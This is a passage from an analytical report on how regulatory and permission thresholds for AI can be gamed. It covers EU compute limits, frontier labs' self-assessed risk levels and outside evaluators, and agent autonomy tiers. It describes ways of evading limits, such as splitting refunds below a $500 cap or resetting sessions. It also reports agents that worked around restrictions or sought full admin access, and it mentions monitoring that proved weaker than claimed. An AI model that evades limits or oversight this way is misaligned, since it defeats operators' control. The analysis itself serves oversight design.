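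The incentive to stay below the threshold is probably weak for the largest developers. In the invented example at the start of this report, a developer stayed below the line only if the duties would have cost more than it gained by crossing. The largest training run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 was 46 times the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A company planning a run of that size would have to give up almost all of that computation to avoid the duties. The incentive should be strongest for a developer whose next model would otherwise land slightly above the threshold. Staying below it still doesn't guarantee lighter treatment, because the Commission can designate models under the threshold too.

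### Do models bunch below the EU threshold?

No published study appears to have tested whether companies adjust AI products to stay in a lighter category. Epoch AI's list of large models can't provide a test because it leaves out models below the threshold. Six of its 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so some developers evidently did not mind slightly exceeding the threshold. But at least one of these models, Inflection-2, came out before EU lawmakers had agreed on the figure.

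The estimates are also too rough to reveal a cluster of models just below the threshold. When Epoch AI checked its method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, on the other side of the threshold. If many developers had stopped at exactly 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the method's average error of a factor of 2.2 would spread the estimates for their models from about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, hiding the cluster.

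A sound test would need the actual compute totals for models on both sides of the threshold, which only developers have. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud providers' billing records could provide a partial check, but they don't cover companies that train models in their own data centers.

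Researchers would then have to estimate how many models would lie at each level if the threshold didn't exist. They could look for similar clusters at figures where no duties begin, as Huang and colleagues did with invented limits on companies' debt. They could also compare models planned before and after the EU settled on 10<sup>25</sup>, or developers that sell in the EU with those that don't. If only models subject to the law clustered just below the threshold, with a gap just above it, that would be strong evidence that the law had affected developers' choices. To show gaming, researchers would also have to test whether the models in the cluster were as dangerous as those above the threshold.

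Without these comparisons, more efficient training could look like avoidance. Suppose several developers need 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to reach a certain level of ability, and a new method halves that figure. Their next models would use 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and fall below the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, even if the Act had no influence on the developers. But more efficient training would not create a sharp cutoff at exactly 10<sup>25</sup>, so a tight cluster just below the threshold would be stronger evidence of avoidance.

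Developers have had commercial reasons to use less training compute. OpenAI used less compute in the main training stage for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article estimates that increasing compute at the earlier rate would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and it had found cheaper ways to improve a model after the main stage. The article doesn't give regulation as a reason.

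A developer's reason for keeping a model below the threshold may matter less to a regulator than the result. The automatic duties do not apply to a dangerous model below the threshold, whether its developer was avoiding the law or saving money.

### The EU's draft answer for high-risk systems

Providers could also try to avoid the EU's high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would make this harder. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, and it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

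According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the draft doesn't let a provider move a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to take part in the final decision. A tool that ranks job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter approves the ranking. Under New York's law, by contrast, a tool can fall outside the rules if the recruiter gives other criteria enough weight.

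The Commission also wants to assess linked systems and agents as a whole. Otherwise, a provider could split a hiring product into one tool that extracts information from CVs, another that compares it with the job description and a third that sorts the results, then claim that each performs only a minor task. This resembles the US rule on linked data centers, except that the Commission would combine functions rather than add up computing power.

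Calling a product general-purpose offers little protection either. According to Data Protection Report, a company that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, for example by building an agent to sift CVs, can itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

Under the draft, a provider may still be able to reach the lighter category by limiting what its system does. On the Commission's narrow reading of the exemptions, a tool that writes job descriptions can be exempt if a recruiter has already listed the tasks and necessary qualifications, but not if the tool works out the qualifications from a general description of the job. A provider that removed this function would have a good claim to the lighter category, because the software would no longer influence who could apply.

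The same reasoning applies to software that assigns work. A system that considers only neutral facts such as availability and location would not be high-risk, while one that also scores workers' reliability would be. Removing the score would eliminate one way the software could treat workers unfairly, even if the company removed it only to avoid the duties for high-risk systems. If the company kept the score and renamed it "availability", the risk to workers would not change.

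## Who decides which risk level a frontier AI model has reached, and can the judgement be inflated?

The company that builds a frontier model (one of the most capable available) also decides its risk level. Under the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or an internal body judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so a company has a reason to judge its model less dangerous than it is. Setting a risk level too low is equivalent to inflating a credit rating.

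### How the three companies assign a level

The EU's legal threshold for the largest models is a number of arithmetic operations, which a developer can count. A capability threshold describes something a model could do or help a person do, so the developer has to infer from tests and other evidence whether a model has reached it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four such thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for the automation of research. The lower weapons threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with only an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

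Anthropic's staff test the models, assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same risk.

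OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High models as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical models as those that could open unprecedented new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but management decides.

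Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, called a safety case, before broad release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favorable review, mainly criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

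| Company | Thresholds | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four described abilities | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned safeguards and, in some cases, outside review |
| OpenAI | High and Critical, in three areas | Management, on an internal group's advice | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Internal governance body | A safety case before broad release |

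Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which for now applies only to AI research, requires a lot of judgement. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the automation of research has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. To conclude this, the company must see or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

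Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, counting both extra computation and more efficient algorithms, two years of progress would make them 81 times better (9 × 9).

### How the thresholds and their consequences have changed

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. It also published stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but did not commit to following them alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

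Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research but can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Otherwise, crossing the threshold has milder consequences than it used to, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid crossing it, but the public is also less protected when a model does.

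Anthropic has also redefined this threshold several times. In 2025 it had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor. The current policy has no threshold for automating entry-level research.

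In April, Anthropic specified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that a model would not meet the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. It reasoned that other forces might continue to offset the acceleration in that case, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Both changes ruled out interpretations under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. The July version took effect one week before the cut-off date for the models in the next Risk Report.

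Anthropic has sometimes changed the safeguards instead. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and later that month it applied the standard for the first time. It said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger from weapons-related models came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it in other ways, such as limiting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

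An AI developer can redefine its own risk thresholds with its board's approval, whereas a borrower has no such power over the definition of a credit rating such as BBB. Anthropic publishes its changes and gives a reason for each, and several of the reasons are persuasive.

### What measurement error does near a threshold

Suppose a company scores models' dangerous ability from 0 to 100 and requires stronger safeguards at 50 or above. A new model's true score is 52, but test errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. A single test will put the model below 50 about 25% of the time. If the company runs three independent tests, the chance that the final score falls below 50 depends heavily on how it combines the results.

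| Evidence the company relies on | Chance that the model appears to be below 50 |
|---|---|
| One test | 25% |
| The lowest of three | 58% |
| The middle of three | 16% |
| The average of three | 12% |
| The highest of three | 2% |

A company that relies on the lowest score will usually miss that the model has crossed the threshold. The same arithmetic applies when a bond issuer publishes the best of three ratings. The company need not be dishonest. Its researchers may get one reassuring result and two worrying ones, look harder for faults in the worrying ones, and find some.

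Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in 2024. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. This explanation is reasonable, but the change gives the company more freedom to see the results before deciding which ones matter.

The burden of proof matters as much as the choice of tests. Suppose the company must apply the safeguards unless a test shows with 95% confidence that the model's true score is below 50. To skip the safeguards, the company would need a test result of about 45 or lower, which a model with a true score of 52 would get only 1% of the time. But the company would also apply unnecessary safeguards to a model with a true score of 47 about 74% of the time.

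OpenAI applied a standard of this kind in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Averaging several tests doesn't help if they all err in the same direction. If each test in the example underestimates the model by 3 points on average, a single test wrongly puts the model below the threshold 63% of the time, and the average of three does so 72% of the time. More testing would make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, although it thought a large underestimate was unlikely. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

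### An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2

One estimate has already come close to a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

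The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so an analyst could defend a figure on either side of the threshold. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a best estimate slightly under 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly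 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concluded from the public report that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

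### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

A test can help rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. When models pass nearly every task, the results show that their ability is at least as high as the hardest task requires, but not how much higher it might be.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy therefore also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable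 model.

Harder tests are slow and expensive to build because people have to do the tasks first. Having two specialists each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

The easiest abilities to test may also be a poor guide to the rest. Developers can train models intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company deciding whether a model could replace its whole research staff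 has to weigh excellent results on checkable tasks against weak results on judgement tasks, and it has no agreed formula for doing so.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. They took the credit rating agencies as a warning that an overseer may become lenient when the companies it oversees choose and pay it, so governments would have to supervise the private regulators too. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper that argues for rigorous outside checks on developers' safety claims, raises the same concern about payment.

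Under current frameworks, the conflict of interest is greater than in credit ratings. A borrower pays the agency that grades it, but an AI developer assigns its own grade, and outsiders review it afterwards if the developer gives them access. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The company decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it decides that the model has not, it may not have to get that decision reviewed.

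The main problem in METR's case is that it depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator that loses access can no longer do the work. A rating agency loses a fee when it loses a client, but METR took no money from Anthropic for its investigation, only free use of the company's models. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) nevertheless argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

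METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was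 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

The terms have since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six evaluators work in the company's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

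Redactions can still keep readers from seeing the evidence behind a judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors have to trust a rating agency that has seen a borrower's private accounts.

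OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control over them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

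OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. But Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

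### The companies' case for assessing themselves

A developer knows its models best and can test them before anyone outside has access. Anthropic also argues that it can't publish everything an outsider would need, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It points out that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own, and describes its use of outside reviewers as an experiment.

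Some of its internal rules make a misleading assessment harder to hide. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board.

These are good reasons for developers to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons for them to make the final decision. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is adequate.

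### Is there evidence of inflated judgements?

Griffin and Tang could compare an agency's CDO ratings with the results of the agency's own rating model and with later downgrades. No similar record exists for the risk levels assigned to AI models, because catastrophes are too rare to count and companies seldom publish all the results behind a decision.

The closest thing to such a comparison is METR's reading of Anthropic's private and public reports on research acceleration. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. This was consistent with its best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a doubling and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. These omissions made the judgement seem safer than the evidence warranted. Anthropic presented a borderline case favorably, but this doesn't prove that it chose a level its own evidence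 contradicted.

Companies have also made judgements that went against their apparent interest. OpenAI announced that Astra might be at its highest risk level when it could have waited for more tests. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

Such announcements are weaker evidence of candor than they seem, because a developer can also use a high capability level to advertise a powerful product to customers and investors, while a borrower gains nothing comparable from a junk rating. Developers probably have the strongest incentive to understate a model's level when the safeguards would delay a release or restrict what paying customers can do, and a weaker incentive when crossing a threshold mainly adds paperwork.

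To find out whether a company inflates its judgements, researchers would need every test result it obtained near a threshold, including those it set aside. If the company consistently gave more weight to reassuring results, and later tests showed that its models were more capable than it had judged, that would be strong evidence of inflation. METR's team at Anthropic may be the first outsiders with enough access to make this comparison, although Anthropic could require them to leave some figures out of their report.

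## How do permission levels for AI agents create cliffs?

A frontier developer decides a model's risk level a few times a year. But the user of an AI agent can change its permission level in the middle of a job by pressing a key, and the agent may then run hundreds of commands without asking for approval. Some agents gain or lose freedom automatically when a payment exceeds a dollar limit or their past performance score crosses a threshold.

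### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates them with an agent that helps research and write a report.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
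| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the work, calling on the agent for help such as summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but can't edit the agent's work directly |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

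These levels don't measure risk. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy but can do little harm. An agent with access to a company's bank account could do a lot of harm even at a low level of autonomy.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 may matter less than it seems. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval. Any difference in risk depends on how carefully the user reads the approval request.

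Under one proposal, a government agency, nonprofit or company would issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the certifier would run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

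To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then give it more and more help until its success rate reached a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 90%, an agent that completes 90% of the tasks alone is at level 5, while one that completes 89% is at level 4 or lower, which is a static cliff. The testers would also need to find out why an agent needed help, since it might be less capable or its developer might have designed it to ask.

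In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also suggest certifying how much autonomy an agent has permission to use, but they warn that a certificate could give false reassurance if nobody can verify its claims. They cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The sites with the worst practices may have had the most to gain from certification, and the same could be true of agents.

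### Levels that describe and levels that restrict

A level can describe how an agent is supposed to behave, or it can be a technical restriction that the agent can't easily exceed. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels modelled on the driving-automation scale and argues that companies must enforce them technically. A policy that limits an agent to test systems doesn't stop it from using live ones if it has access to them.

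Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also suggests requiring more senior approval for higher levels. A business owner could authorize a Level 1 agent, but only executives could authorize a Level 4 agent. A team in a hurry would then have a reason to describe a Level 4 agent as Level 3. If the level were only a label and didn't restrict what the agent could do, the agent could still act as freely as before.

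Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two separate controls, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The sandbox sets technical limits on which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent has to ask before going beyond those limits. By default, Codex can edit files in the user's project folder and run routine commands there, and it asks before doing anything else. Selecting "Full access" in the Codex app removes both the sandbox and the requests for approval at once.

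A company can rule this option out. The settings OpenAI has published from its own use of Codex let staff choose only the two modes that keep the sandbox. OpenAI also offers a feature that sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this feature changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar division. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A "bypass permissions" mode skips nearly all checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, these modes determine whether the agent asks before it acts, while the sandbox and other forms of isolation determine what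 its actions can reach. An approval mode therefore protects the user only as well as the person or model reviewing the actions does.

### A $500 limit and $1,920 in refunds

Companies can also limit an agent by the size of each action. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a tool that may pay refunds of "$500 or less". The actual rule permits only amounts below $500, so the system would refuse a refund of exactly $500 even though the description allows it.

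Suppose a company lets its agent pay any refund below $500 and sends larger ones to an employee for review. A customer asks for $1,920 back. An employee would review a single payment of that size, but the agent could pay the same amount without review by making four payments of $480, each of which complies with the limit.

The agent might not have split the refund to avoid the $500 limit. The customer may have returned four items that cost $480 each. A cluster of refunds just below $500 wouldn't prove gaming either, since many products cost $499. Several refunds to one customer that together exceed the limit would be a more useful warning sign.

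The fault arises because the rule checks each payment separately. AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that standard rules in its system consider only the current request. Newer rules can also consider the agent's earlier actions, and InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, lists a running total among the checks they can make. If a $1,000 limit on the total were added, the system would allow the first two refunds, together worth $960, and block the third, which would bring the total to $1,440.

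However, the total covers only one session (a series of requests that share an identifier) and can't go back more than 24 hours. The company's own software supplies the identifier. If it starts a new session for every refund, the total resets to zero each time and all four payments go through. AWS gives the same warning about limits on the number of actions.

An agent might also exceed the total by sending all four requests at once. AWS records the result of an action only after the action is complete, so a rule that adds up completed refunds could allow the other requests before the system has recorded the first payment. AWS advises developers to wait for each result before sending a request that depends on it.

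A company can also run these rules in a mode that logs the result of each check without enforcing it. This is useful for testing, but the limit doesn't restrict the agent until the company turns on enforcement.

### Promotion and demotion by score

AWS's 2026 *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which agents earn more freedom by performing well. Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 100, calculated over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers.

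| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write data, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Anything, with an audit afterwards |

Software outside the agent enforces the tiers by checking every request to use a tool, so the agent can't move itself to a higher tier by ignoring an instruction. When one agent passes a task to another, AWS also applies the lowest tier in the chain, so neither agent can use the other's higher tier to gain more freedom.

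The scale still has static cliffs. An agent needs a person's approval for high-risk actions if it scores 70 but not if it scores 71. The scale also has a dynamic cliff, because an agent immediately loses permissions if its safety measure falls below a set floor or the system detects hostile instructions in its input. Immediate demotion makes sense if someone has hijacked the agent, but it could also interrupt a legitimate job, for example after the agent has canceled a customer's old contract but before it has set up the new one.

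Chance can decide an agent's tier when its reliability is near the threshold. Suppose a company uses a simpler score, the percentage of an agent's last 50 actions that were correct, and requires at least 71 for the Trusted tier. An agent that is right 72% of the time belongs in that tier, but it has a 43% chance of scoring 70 or less on any given set of 50 actions. If the company reassesses the agent after every new set of 50, the agent will change tiers at about half of the reassessments, even though its reliability has not changed.

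AWS's score should be steadier because it combines five measures, although one confusing request could lower several of them at once. AWS also makes agents less likely to flip between permission levels by setting the promotion score five points above the demotion score.

Combining measures can also hide a weakness. An agent with perfect scores on the other four measures could enter the top tier with an accuracy score of 84 and stay there until its accuracy fell to about 64. AWS's design sets a separate minimum only for safety.

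### A record of easy work

None of AWS's five measures accounts for how hard the tasks were. Suppose an agent handles 95% of address changes correctly but only 60% of billing disputes. After 50 address changes, its expected accuracy is 95%. If a company promoted agents on accuracy alone, this one would qualify for the top tier, and the company might then give it billing disputes.

The mistake would show up in the score slowly, because the old successes leave the 50-action record one at a time. The agent's expected score would not fall below 71 until it had handled 35 disputes, about 14 of them wrongly. Feng and colleagues' certificates might not prevent this either. They must be renewed when an agent gets a new tool or environment, but an agent may get harder work with the same tools in the same environment.

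Supervision also seems lighter on harder work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that checking every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that experienced users may both attempt harder work and give agents more freedom. The figures don't show whether the agents had earned this freedom on easier tasks. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages may be lower.

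### How people use approvals

The same study followed users of Claude Code as they gained experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

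That is plausible for software, which users can test before release. It may not apply where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The data came from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting a setting they had never chosen.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the single actions were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

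An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research firm asked 1,053 paid testers to use the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands but still allowed 116.

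The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who were. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because a model judged the harm and because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

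Habitual approval also makes AWS's trust score less reliable, because the score depends partly on how often operators reject an agent's proposals. If they reject 30%, the safety measure can't exceed 70, but the limit rises to 97 if they reject only 3%, as Claude Code's users do. An agent could therefore reach the top tier because its operators had stopped reading its requests.

Users can also raise an agent's permission level without changing its official mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code, even in Manual mode. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules so that the classifier can review the commands they would have approved.

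In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The user then faces the kind of request that most of the testers approved without noticing the danger.

### Who gains from a higher level

Vendors gain when their agents can work for longer without stopping. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for most interactive sessions, so its safety comparison supports a decision that also makes its product more attractive. Outside firms ran some of the tests. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic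 strengthened it.

A user in a hurry benefits immediately from loosening an agent's permissions, while the harm from a mistake may come later and fall on an employer or a customer. Claude Code makes loosening them easy. When the agent asks to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and gives the agent more freedom for the rest of the session.

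A strict level can also make people choose a much looser one. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode would be stricter for these users, which is a good argument for offering a level between having to approve every action and having no checks.

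The agent may also try to exceed its limits if its training has rewarded it for finishing tasks. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier blocked it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

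An agent that is only trying to complete its task can exceed an unenforced limit, so these incidents don't show that the models wanted more freedom for its own sake. Feng and colleagues raise the further possibility that an agent with goals of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

Agents also sometimes limit themselves. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic could not tell whether it stopped at the right moments. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking.

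## Can tiers make AI systems fail at the same time?

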